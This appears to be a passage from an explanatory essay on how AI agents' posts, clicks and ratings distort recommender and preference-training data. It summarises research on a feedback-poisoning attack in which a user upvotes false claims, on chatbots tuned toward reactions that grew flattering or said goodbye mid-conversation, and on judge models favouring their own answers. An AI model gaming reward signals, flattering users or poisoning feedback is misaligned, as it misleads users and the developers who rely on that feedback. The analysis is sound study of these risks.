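Labels also have to reach the developers who train models. Even when a site labels a review as agent-written, text extraction may discard the label along with the page's menus. Sites should therefore put the label in a standard place, and extraction tools should keep it attached to the right comment.

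### Three posts

Labelling Ana's review as agent-written is better than excluding it, which would lose her two facts, or treating the agent's prose as a traveller's own. If she agrees, the site could improve on the label by storing her dictated sentences with the finished review, so that a trainer could use her own words and ignore the rest. The site also has a record that she booked and paid for the room, which makes it more likely that she stayed there.

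Suppose an agent that manages a user's calendar finds that a free date-handling program puts 29 February in the wrong week. The user has allowed it to report faults, so it posts a description, a short test that reproduces the error, and a fix. The maintainers confirm that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new, then adopt the fix. A human/bot filter would discard the report because no person wrote any of it, but the report contains new information that anyone with a copy of the program can check.

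A trainer should keep this report and label it. A test covers only what its writer thought of, and an agent that writes both the test and the fix can make the same mistake in both. If a model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, the label lets the trainer find that model's other reports. The trainer should also keep the maintainers' replies, because a wrong report can be just as fluent and confident as a right one.

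Suppose a man who opposes a new airport tells his agent to say so under every local news story, and the agent posts a thousand differently worded comments without hiding that it is an AI. If all the comments are on crawled pages, about 40 or 50 would reach a corpus like Dolma 3. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much, because the deduplication step that Graf and colleagues tested compares whole pages and had no effect on how many comments survived.

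Repetition of this kind can affect a model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text that included passages favouring one company over a rival. When those passages made up 0.001% of the text, the largest model favoured that company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. After both models were tuned on ordinary conversations and safety examples, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. Tuning therefore removed most of the effect, at least in models far smaller than commercial ones.

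The thousand comments contain one person's opinion, so a trainer should keep one or two of them. Dropping them all would erase a view that somebody holds. But if a thousand residents had each asked an agent to object, the comments might look almost identical, and a trainer who removed near-duplicates would count a thousand people as one. The text can't distinguish these cases, but a pseudonym for each user can, at least within one site. If the man's agent posted on fifty news sites under fifty unrelated pseudonyms, a trainer could still count him fifty times.

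### Whether authorship matters

It hardly matters that a model wrote the bug report, because the evidence came from running the program, which would have failed the test whatever the model predicted. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios he worries that models will run short of knowledge that doesn't depend on them (*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). A trainer who wants such knowledge should prefer the bug report to a human post that repeats what many other pages already say.

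The same reasoning works less well for Ana. Nobody can repeat her night in Lisbon to check it, and "I couldn't sleep" is evidence only if somebody was lying awake. So it matters a great deal that a person supplied the fact, and much less who wrote the sentences around it. A review that a hotel's competitor invents and types by hand is worse training data than Ana's, even though a human wrote every word. A trainer needs to know whose opinion the airport comments express in order to count it once, and would need to know that just as much if the man had typed all thousand himself.

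New, checkable information is therefore a better reason to keep a post than human authorship. But a policy that kept only checkable posts would favour subjects like software faults, prices and opening hours over personal impressions, such as what a neighbourhood feels like at night or why somebody dislikes an airport. For impressions like these, the trainer should look for a record that a person supplied the claim, and keep the post with an "unknown" label if there isn't one.

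## Clicks, votes and purchases made by agents

A trainer can at least read Ana's review and look for the two facts in it. Her agent's forty page views contain no words, so a trainer can learn from them only with a theory of why visitors click, and the usual theories are about people.

### How sites infer taste from clicks

People click more often on results near the top of a page, partly because many never look further down. A click model is a statistical model that infers from clicks or votes how relevant an item is. The simplest kind, the position-based model, multiplies two numbers:

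chance of a click = chance that a visitor looks at that position × chance that a visitor who looks at the item clicks on it

Suppose 90% of visitors look at the first hotel on a page and 20% look at the tenth, while 9% of all visitors click on the first and 4% click on the tenth. The first gets more clicks, but only 10% of the people who looked at it clicked on it, compared with 20% for the tenth, so the site should move the tenth up.

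Recommendation systems also try to estimate what each guest likes. Some use item similarity. If guests who book one hotel often book another, the site suggests the second to anyone who booked the first. Others learn a profile of each guest. Matrix factorisation, for example, gives every guest and hotel a short list of numbers, then predicts interest by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If Ana's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2 and a hotel's are 0.8 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. Training adjusts the numbers until the hotels each guest chose score higher than the ones they didn't.

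Human logs are also a flawed record of taste. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of a jazz lover whose log shows no interest in jazz because the music service only suggests pop. Sites have had about two decades to learn to correct such distortions in people's data, but their corrections may not work for data from agents.

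### What changes when an agent clicks

A profile of Ana is useful because her tastes this month help predict what she will want next month, but her agent's clicks depend on the current errand and on the model that runs the agent. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) points out that many agents keep little or no memory between sessions. The model's tendencies then determine any choice that Ana's instructions leave open, and these can change overnight if the operator switches models.

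Agents also don't read a page the way people do, so a correction designed for human visitors can make agent data less accurate. Suppose agents look at all ten hotels and click on 10% of what they see, wherever it is. The tenth hotel gets clicks from 10% of agents. A site that applies its human correction divides this by 20%, the share of people expected to see the tenth hotel, and concludes that half of those who saw it were interested, which is five times the true figure.

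Finally, a person who opens a hotel's page is usually curious about that hotel, whereas an agent may open it only to rule it out. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, observe that recommendation research has always assumed that a human receives each recommendation and acts on it. That assumption will probably hold for longer at Spotify, where they work, than at a travel site. Sun (2026) explains why in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*. Nobody can listen to a song on someone else's behalf, because the value is in the experience. With a purchase, the value is in the result, so people can happily leave the searching, including Ana's forty page views, to an agent.

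### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook has given researchers a large public record of how agents vote and which communities they choose. The site opened on 28 January 2026 and is laid out like Reddit. Agents post and comment in topic-based communities called submolts, and their votes on each other's contributions determine a score called karma. Owners write files that set an agent's personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that the site had more than 1.5 million agents by late February. Some of these "agents" may be people, because anyone can write a program that posts through an agent's account. In one spam campaign, about 5,000 posts appeared in a single minute.

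Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how agents' votes affect a click model. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first 12 days. They scored the agents on karma, a verified email address and similar signals, and counted the top 40% as well validated and the bottom 40% as poorly validated.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a position-based model on agents' upvotes, replacing more and more of the well-validated agents with poorly validated ones. They measured AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a random upvoted item above a random item without an upvote. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586 when poorly validated agents supplied half of the training data. They report this as a drop of 8.5%, but the model lost almost 40% of its advantage over guessing.

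The experiment shows that some agents' votes are much worse training data than others'. But it compares agents only with other agents, so it can't show what happens when agents' clicks are added to a log of human clicks. The poorly validated group may also contain a lot of spam, which any sensible policy would drop. Karma, which comes from votes, makes up a fifth of the validation score, so the groups already differed on something close to what the model had to predict.

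Li and colleagues used a larger archive, covering about 175,000 agents over ten weeks. They tested nine ways to predict which communities an agent would post or comment in for the first time. Each method used the first nine weeks of data to suggest ten communities for each agent. Recall is the share of the communities an agent first used in the tenth week that were among its ten suggestions.

| Method | What it relies on | Recall |
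|---|---|---|
| Item similarity | Communities that share many agents | 2.36% |
| Graph method | The network of links between agents and communities | 2.36% |
| Popularity | One list of the busiest communities | 2.32% |
| Sequence method | The order in which an agent used communities | 2.32% |
| Matrix factorisation | A learned profile of each agent | 1.53% |
| User similarity | Agents with similar histories | 1.52% |
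| Hybrid | A learned profile plus the content of the agent's posts | 1.31% |
| Content only | The content of the agent's posts | 0.56% |
| Random | Nothing | 0.00% |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. A single list of busy communities did as well as anything that used an agent's history, and better than the four methods that model each agent's taste. Lack of data doesn't fully explain this. Even among agents with at least 100 posts and comments, matrix factorisation found only 0.24% of the new communities, compared with 0.84% for item similarity.

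The agents' descriptions of themselves, such as "Crypto-native entity", didn't help either. Used alone, they found 0.11% of the new communities, and adding them to item similarity didn't consistently improve the results. This is a weak test of personas, though, because over a third of the agents had no description and the typical description was 33 characters long.

The votes were more useful. When Li and colleagues gave more weight to contributions that had earned karma, recall for item similarity rose from 2.36% to 5.58%, while matrix factorisation barely improved. Agents' votes therefore contained information about communities, but little about the tastes of individual agents.

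Li and colleagues suspect that agents have weak tastes because they share a few underlying models and their owners rarely tell them what to like. That is plausible, but the test left out communities an agent had already used, where a lasting taste would be easiest to see. Li and colleagues also didn't run the nine methods on a comparable human forum, and Sun notes that complex methods often fail to beat simple, well-tuned ones on human data too. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between agents and people than it first appears.

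Neither study included human users, so neither shows how much agents would harm recommendations for people. Agents on Moltbook also differ from agents that run errands, because nobody has to approve, pay for or live with their choice of community. Their votes are closer to the five-star rating that Ana's agent gave without asking than to her booking.

### What shopping agents choose

Experiments on shopping are closer to Ana's errand. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that displays eight products in two rows of four. They asked AI models to pick a good product for someone with no particular requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, they made 500 versions of the page, with random changes to the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

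Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose products in the top row more often, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left column, Claude from the middle two, and Gemini from the right two. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

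The models also preferred different products. With positions shuffled, Claude picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A store that learned from such an agent's purchases would have recorded the update as a sudden change in customers' taste.

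Those models are now old, and more recent studies mostly find smaller position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended a hotel 2 to 4 percentage points less often when it was not first on the list. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when it had little other basis for choosing. The paper warns that anyone who infers preferences from agents' choices may end up "reporting position as preference".

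People also have this bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found it stronger in humans than in most of the AI agents it tested. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 agent sessions with records of human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and rank affected them less, but they were most likely to skip listings in the middle. More reasoning effort reduced that tendency in every model that showed it.

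A site would therefore need a separate correction for each model, and perhaps for each effort setting, instead of treating agents as people with a stronger or weaker bias. It would also have to log which model made each click. The provenance record has an entry for the model, but few agents currently supply even the operator's name.

Agents can also exaggerate what their users want. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in more than 80,000 trials, and gave the same pairs to 30 people. A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points among the people and by 30 to 80 points for most of the models. With so few people, the human figure is uncertain, but the gap is very large. When the researchers told an agent that its user was on a tight budget, price dominated its choices.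 Instructions about ratings or expert advice had similar effects. The log does then reflect the user's wishes, but it may make someone who mildly prefers cheap hotels look like someone who cares only about price.

Descriptions written by AI seem to have an advantage with AI shoppers. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would recommend. The models consistently preferred the AI's version, though only slightly when GPT-3.5 had written it. Allouah and colleagues gave a model the sales figures for all eight products and had it rewrite one product's description to appeal more to AI shoppers, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect,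 but one raised the product's share by 23.6 points.

That experiment tested text optimised for agents, and a human copywriter given the same sales figures might have done as well. In the first study in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools, and all five models tested preferred sales copy to a neutral description. In later tests, agents gave claims they could check no more weight than empty praise. So some of the apparent preference for AI writing may be a preference for writing that sounds like an advertisement. Either way, a hotel could gain thousands of agent clicks by rewriting its description, and a system that learned from those clicks would recommend the hotel to people too.

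### Should sites exclude agents?

Li and colleagues suggest that sites identify agents and exclude them from both training and evaluation. The case for this is strong if a site wants to know what people like. With agents removed from the data, the site's corrections for position would again fit the visitors in its log, and an update to a popular model would no longer look like a change in customers' taste.

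Agent activity in test data can also lead a site to choose the wrong system for people. Suppose a hotel booking site is testing two recommendation systems. For people, a personalised system finds 30% of the hotels they go on to book, and a simple popularity list finds 25%. For agents, the figures are 15% and 30%. If agents make up more than a quarter of the test data, the popularity list gets the higher overall score, and the site may replace the system that works better for people.

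But excluding agent sessions also removes data about the people who depend on agents. Suppose 4% of a hotel booking site's guests need step-free rooms, and three-quarters of them book through agents because the site is hard for them to use. Among other guests, a quarter use agents. If the site drops all agent sessions, guests who need step-free rooms fall from 4% of its data to about 1.4%. Hotels with ramps and lifts will look less popular than they are and move down the results. The guests who most need good recommendations will get worse ones, and the site's operators won't notice because the test data excludes agent sessions too.

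The same would happen to anyone who delegates more than average, such as people who can't read the site's language or have little time to browse.

If a site wants to estimate human taste, the Moltbook results support excluding votes that agents cast on their own initiative, but not room bookings that a person approved and paid for. The site can also evaluate its system separately on sessions that people browsed themselves and sessions that agents handled. This protects the personalised system in the example above and shows whether the site is failing guests who use agents.

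Sun proposes keeping the user's and the agent's histories together and recording which of them made each request and for what goal. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would at least keep the blind traveller's bookings connected to him. The site would still have to decide which parts of the joint history reflect his taste.

### The path and the outcome

One way to decide how to treat data from an agent's hotel booking is to separate the search from the outcome. The search includes everything the agent did to find a hotel, while the outcome is which hotel the user accepted and how the stay turned out.

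| Record | Whose decision it mostly reflects | What a site can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, pages opened, time on each page | The agent's | How that model searches |
| The shortlist the agent gave the user | The agent's | Which items the user could choose from |
| The user's pick from the shortlist | The user's | The user's taste among those items |
| A purchase the user did not see in advance | The agent's, within the user's instructions | Little until the user reacts |
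| A return, cancellation or complaint the user asked for | The user's | That something was wrong, and perhaps what |
| A repeat purchase the user asked for | The user's | That the item was worth having again |

*AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models this split mathematically for cases where an agent makes a shortlist and a customer picks from it. One set of weights describes which products the agent tends to show, and another describes which of those the customer tends to buy. Suppose agents put Hotel A on 1,000 shortlists and Hotel B on 6,000, and customers book A 500 times and B 1,500 times. B gets three times as many bookings, but customers chose A half the time they saw it and B only a quarter of the time. If the other hotels on the shortlists were similar, customers prefer A even though agents prefer B.

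A site can do this calculation only if it knows what was on the shortlist. The booking site could see that Ana's agent opened forty pages but not which hotel it showed her, so the agent's operator would have to share that. Her shortlist had only one hotel, so her agreement shows that she found it acceptable, but not that she preferred it to the other thirty-nine.

Using outcomes also fits the recommendation by Abdollahpouri and colleagues to judge a system less by clicks and more by whether it met the user's goals and limits. They also recommend counting how often a person overrules the agent when the two share the work. An override is especially informative because it shows where the user's preference differed from the agent's choice.

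Still, keeping something is weak evidence of liking it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. A chatbot that promoted randomly selected books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, they found no significant drop in how much people valued it. The promoted books may have been just as good, or the dollar test may have been too crude to detect a difference. Either way, a store that looked only at which books people kept would not have noticed that a chatbot had steered the choice.

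Some purchases have no clear outcome to record. Ana can't return three nights in Lisbon, so the site's records show a completed stay and no complaint, though she barely slept. Her review is the only evidence that something went wrong, so sites have good reason to connect reviews to bookings. People also don't bother to return cheap things they dislike. And an agent may handle returns under a standing instruction, such as to send back anything that gets cheaper within a week. Such a return is due to the price and not a fault in the product, so returns, like purchases, need a label showing how much the person delegated to the agent.

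An agent's votes are even harder to interpret than its purchases, because a vote gives the user nothing to keep, return or complain about. If the user read the post and told the agent to upvote it, the vote is evidence of the user's opinion. Otherwise, no later event could show whether the user agreed.

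## Ratings and approvals that agents give to AI models

Ana's agent cast a vote of this kind when it gave the booking site's chatbot five stars without asking her.

### How feedback becomes preference data

Chatbots and coding tools collect several kinds of feedback, and developers turn each into training examples differently:

- A thumbs-up or an emoji reaction marks one answer with a yes. The developer can train a reward model to predict the chance of a yes for any answer.
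- A choice between two answers gives a winner and a loser.
- An edit also gives a pair. The user's corrected version is the winner, and the model's draft is the loser.
- Accepted code works like a thumbs-up. The editing software records whether the programmer kept the lines that the model suggested.

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot to be more likely to write the winner of each pair and less likely to write the loser. A related method, KTO, uses yes-or-no ratings of single responses instead of pairs.

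All of this assumes that a person read the answer and reacted to it. An agent can produce the same records without a person reading the answer. If Ana's agent rewrites a chatbot's draft before showing it to her, the log contains an edit that treats the agent's wording as better than the chatbot's.

### What Meta learned from "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a message and choose a heart, the "Love" reaction, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They used hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later.

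They then tuned the chatbot with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In live tests, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than a version with no weight on them. A version with a larger weight received 28% more, an increase from about 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28.

But helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the training had rewarded goodbyes. In some conversations, the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing.

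In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers.

By March 2026, another team at Meta had concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found four biases:

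- Users often ignore a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can score the activity and ignore the answer.
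- The reward models relied too much on whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation.

The team kept two predictors, one for whether the user gives a thumbs-up and one for whether the user replies within ten minutes, but used them only to help rank candidate answers for training. Comparisons by trained annotators remained the main reward.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues had already seen the goodbyes, and the 28% figure counts the same reaction that the training was designed to increase, so it can't show whether the training served people better.

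Agents would add new distortions to these signals. An agent replies within seconds because its task is unfinished, so its reply isn't evidence of whether the conversation was enjoyable. Reactions are also so rare that a few agents could account for most of them. Suppose people send 990,000 messages and react to one answer in a thousand, which makes 990 reactions. If agents send 10,000 messages and react to one answer in ten, they add 1,000 more.

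Deleting the agents' heart reactions wouldn't fully fix this. Han and colleagues counted an answer without a heart as a negative rating, so every answer given to an agent that never reacts would count as negative. Since agents mostly run errands, the reward model might learn to give low scores to answers about bookings and opening hours. In data like this, where a missing heart counts against an answer, a trainer has to remove the agent's whole session, including the answers it didn't rate.

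### Four things a rating can mean

When an agent clicks thumbs-down, the click may carry any of four signals:

| Signal | Example | Can it stand in for the user's preference? | What else it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict the agent relays | Ana says the chatbot's answer was useless, and the agent clicks for her | Yes | |
| A prediction of her verdict | The answer is long, and Ana usually dislikes long answers | No, unless the trainer has checked such predictions against real verdicts | Choosing which answers to show people |
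| The agent's own judgement | The agent's model scores the answer as unclear | No | AI feedback, if the trainer knows which model it came from |
| A test result | The agent calls the number the chatbot gave for late check-in, and the number is dead | No | Evidence that the answer was wrong |

Of the four, only a relayed verdict is human preference data in the ordinary sense, but the agent can still relay it inaccurately. If Ana says the answer was "fine, I suppose" and the agent turns that into five stars, the trainer learns that she approved but overestimates how much. The agent should pass on her words along with the stars.

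Predictions are harder to classify because the evidence seems mixed. AI twins' predictions of how their owners would rate other people had a correlation of only about 0.24 with the owners' actual ratings. Meta's heart model also predicts a human verdict, but across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that people actually gave. Meta predicted an average over many messages, where individual differences cancel out, while an agent that rates for Ana has to predict her individual reactions. Meta also trained its predictor on real hearts and checked it against new ones. If agents' predicted reactions are logged as real ones, that check becomes weaker because the developer is partly comparing predictions with other predictions.

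A test result can be better evidence than a human thumbs-up. Ana might have liked the answer with the dead phone number until she tried to call. If an agent runs a program's tests before accepting a code suggestion, its acceptance shows that the code passed them; otherwise, the acceptance is only a model's judgement. But passing tests doesn't show that the programmer likes the design or could maintain the code, so a trainer should use test results to teach correctness and find other evidence for teaching taste.

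A single rating button doesn't show which type of signal an agent is sending. Sites that want feedback from agents could offer them a separate form with fields for the type of signal and, for test results, a description of what the agent tried. If the type isn't recorded, a trainer should treat an agent's click as the judgement of the agent's own model, because that is the least informative of the likely interpretations.

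### Do models prefer their own answers?

The value of an agent's own judgement depends partly on whether models judge fairly. Many researchers have reported self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. How often a model picks its own answer does not by itself show this bias, because a model that writes the best answers should pick them often.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. If the other seven models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two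 places.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked them first, and its bias was 0.97 places. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers first, but still ranked these weak answers higher than the other models did. Doctors haven't finished checking the answers, so the bias is measured against other models' rankings, which could also be wrong.

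Judges also favoured answers from the other model in their family. Ansari and colleagues report a family-wide bias of 1.27 places, but caution that this average includes each model's ranking of itself. If both averages weight the eight models equally, one can calculate that a model placed its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher. A trainer who excluded only ratings from the identical model would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

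Other studies find much less self-preference, or none. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments with an added control. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when a rival's was better, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. On a set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers about 65% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 42%, so only 23 points were related to authorship. Across all the experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Judges mostly voted for bad answers because they didn't recognize them as bad. A real bias remained for some models, especially larger ones, but nearly all the models tested are now old.

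Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without the influence of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rated one another's choices. No self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. However, models rated a set of choices 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, perhaps because a model recognizes itself less reliably from a product name than from the words "your own".

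The bias vanished when there was no text to judge, so style is a plausible cause. A popular theory is that models rate text higher when they find it predictable, as their own text tends to be. The evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among highly predictable answers, and that it was stronger when the judge recognised its own work. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small models through training and found that their stories became more predictable while their preference for predictable stories barely changed.

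A model that favors its own style or overlooks its own mistakes will rate its own answers too highly. The cause matters to a trainer mainly because it affects the remedy. If judges mainly fail to spot errors, an unrelated model that is weak on the same questions will approve the same bad answers.

### Leakage between related models

Models from different companies can still be related, because developers often train one model on another's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge model favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the results.

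Their leakage score works like this. Suppose GPT-4o reports that its student wins 60% of comparisons, while Gemini reports that the same student wins 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess for both judges, each with its own student. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

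| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The bias was greater on subjective questions than on mathematics. The judges recognised their students' writing no better than chance. But a small program trained to tell the three kinds of student apart succeeded 82% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up their teachers' habits. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9%.

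Leakage doesn't appear everywhere. In the original study, whose models date from 2024, the GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost none. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested for it with newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on an AI coach for dental hygiene. It found no clear sign that judges favoured student models from their own family or those trained on their family's data. The test covered only two student models and one narrow subject. Answers in that subject are fairly factual, so the result fits the finding that leakage is mostly a problem for matters of taste.

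Ratings of a chatbot's tone, length or friendliness are matters of taste. A trainer who receives them from an agent should want to know which model the agent runs on and, ideally, whose answers that model learned from, though developers rarely publish the latter.

### An agent that rates the model it runs on

The hardest case for a trainer is when the booking site's chatbot and Ana's agent run on the same model. The agent's bias toward familiar prose is only one of the reasons.

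An agent will tend to miss the errors that matter most. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, 150 of them because the model has false beliefs, for example about Portuguese tourist tax. An agent with the same false beliefs will approve those 150 answers, and the developer will then train the model to be more confident in those mistakes. A person, or a model with different gaps in its knowledge, would catch some of them.

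The agent's judgement also gives the developer almost nothing new, because the developer already has the model and can have it grade a million answers overnight. The only information worth collecting is what the agent learned from outside the model, such as Ana's reaction or the dead phone number.

Finally, ratings may pass on a rater's traits even when nobody can see those traits in the ratings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored them. The judge was a copy of the student that the researchers had given a favourite animal. The student never saw the animal's name, but its preference shifted measurably towards that animal in 17 of 46 valid settings. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

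This effect was tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the models were far smaller than any commercial chatbot. The judge also gave finely graded scores, which can carry more hidden information than a thumbs-up. Still, the experiment suggests that reading a sample of agents' ratings can't establish that the ratings are harmless, and that the risk is greatest when the rater and the rated model share a base model.

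### Whether good feedback dilutes bad feedback

A developer might accept all these flaws because agents are a minority and thousands of honest human ratings should outweigh theirs. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with deliberately bad feedback. The attacker in the study is an ordinary user who can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down but has no direct access to the training data. The attacker gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time, then rates the false claim up and the true one down. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the result.

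When 200 of 2,000 ratings were bad, the model went from choosing a false claim about an invented animal on 5% of two-option questions to choosing it on as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a routine check would have missed the change. For false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The attack's success depended much more on the number of bad ratings than on their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the bad ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback covers other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

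The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were bad, only 16% of answers repeated the false facts. Insecure code was an exception. The model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make that pattern more likely. The effects were also far smaller with DPO than with KTO. Commercial developers use larger models and filter their feedback, so these percentages don't predict what would happen to ChatGPT.

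The study undermines the general belief that other ratings will dilute a small biased share, because 1% of the ratings was enough to change the model's choices. The experiment included no honest agents, but an honest agent's ratings can also all push in one direction, as when a popular agent always prefers answers with bullet points. Limits on how often one account can vote would catch the attacker but miss the agent, because its ratings come from many real users who have done nothing wrong.

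Agreement among raters, a common check on noisy feedback, would fail in the same way. Nie and colleagues had three annotators review each comparison. On the comparisons where all three agreed, training improved a reward model's accuracy by about four points, while on single annotators' labels the gain was hard to see. Unanimity is useful there because three people seldom make the same mistake by accident, but three agents running the same model often would.

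### AI feedback that developers choose

Developers need not avoid learning from AI judgements, and many use them on purpose. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the developer writes down principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. A model compares pairs of answers according to those principles, and the developer trains a reward model on these comparisons in place of some human ones.

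An agent's unrequested star rating and a comparison made for constitutional AI are both a model's opinion of a model's answer, but the developer knows and controls less about the agent's rating. When developers collect AI feedback deliberately, they pick the judge, write its instructions, decide which answers it sees and record the result as AI feedback. When an agent leaves a rating, the developer usually doesn't know which model gave it or what its instructions were, which might include "be positive" or "finish quickly", and may believe that a person gave the rating.

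Control doesn't remove the biases. In the medical study, self-preference was about the same whether or not the judges had written criteria. But a developer who knows the judge can measure its bias and correct for it. Li and colleagues tried several corrections on GPT-4's judgements of its students' answers. Asking the judge to be fair didn't help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples worked best, cutting the gap between errors in the students' favour and errors against them from 17.8 points to 7.3. A developer can also use judges from several families, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, or bring in people where the judges disagree.

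A developer who wants a model's opinion should ask a model directly, because the developer then knows the conditions and can put the same question to another judge. An agent's rating is worth adding only when it includes information from outside the agent, such as the user's words or a test result.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, separates AI writing from human judgement in a way that trainers could copy. Contributors write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs propose notes too. As with notes by people, these would appear only if people with different viewpoints rated them helpful. X revises the system often, so anyone training on its ratings should check which rules applied when contributors gave those ratings.

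The condition about viewpoints is built into the scoring. The system predicts each rating with a form of matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

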